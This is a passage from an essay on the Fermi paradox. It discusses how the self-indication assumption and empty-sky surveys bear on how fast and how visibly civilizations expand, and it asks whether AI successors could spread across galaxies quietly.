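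Olson and Ord also use the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule for reasoning as if we were randomly selected from all possible observers. The rule favors slow expansion because it leaves more room for civilizations like ours. Someone who initially thought top speeds of 0.1c and 0.9c equally likely would become 99.9 percent confident in 0.1c after applying the rule. If a survey certain to notice every visible expander then found none, the two speeds would be equally likely again. If the survey would notice only 1 percent of them, confidence in 0.1c would still be 98.5 percent after it found none. Olson and Ord don't estimate how many expanders existing data would have revealed. The more expanders are quiet, the less we can learn about their speed from the data.

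A survey also cannot change their estimate of how likely a civilization like ours is to expand. They are so uncertain about how often such civilizations arise that an empty sky could mean either that few exist or that few expand.

The self-indication assumption would also favor quiet expanders that let new civilizations arise, because a universe full of them could contain many more observers like us. We might live in their territory without knowing it, and Friederich and Wenmackers doubt that we could detect them even in the Solar System. But the assumption favors any theory that predicts enough observers like us, so it gives us more reason to keep the possibility in mind than to believe it.

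Hanson and colleagues infer from the empty sky that expansion happens at more than half the speed of light. Quiet expansion would also undermine this inference, which they accept fails if the visible changes are too subtle for us to have noticed. Expansion could then be slower, with more settled territories in view. These territories would probably be transparent, and astronomers could look for long circular arcs where they border unsettled space.

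### AI successors that are fast but not loud

Machines can expand quietly more easily than living settlers can, because they don't need habitable planets or large ships. A race for distant galaxies selects for machines that launch early and travel fast, but their visibility depends mostly on what they do after they arrive. If a thin swarm of collectors can power the next launch, collecting the rest of the star's energy gives them almost no advantage in the race. AI successors could therefore be selected for speed without being easy to see. Rees and Livio suggest that we see no machine civilizations because they may not expand, but another possible explanation is that they expand without leaving visible traces.

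The AIs that left no visible trace would mostly be ones that wanted little from each star, such as a backup, an observation post or an early warning of attack. An AI that wanted to use as many stars as possible would soon become visible. With direct launches, it wouldn't need the galaxies behind the frontier to keep expanding quickly, so it could start building in them as soon as it arrived. An AI that wanted to save its energy for the far future would have to stop the stars from shining, which would also be visible.
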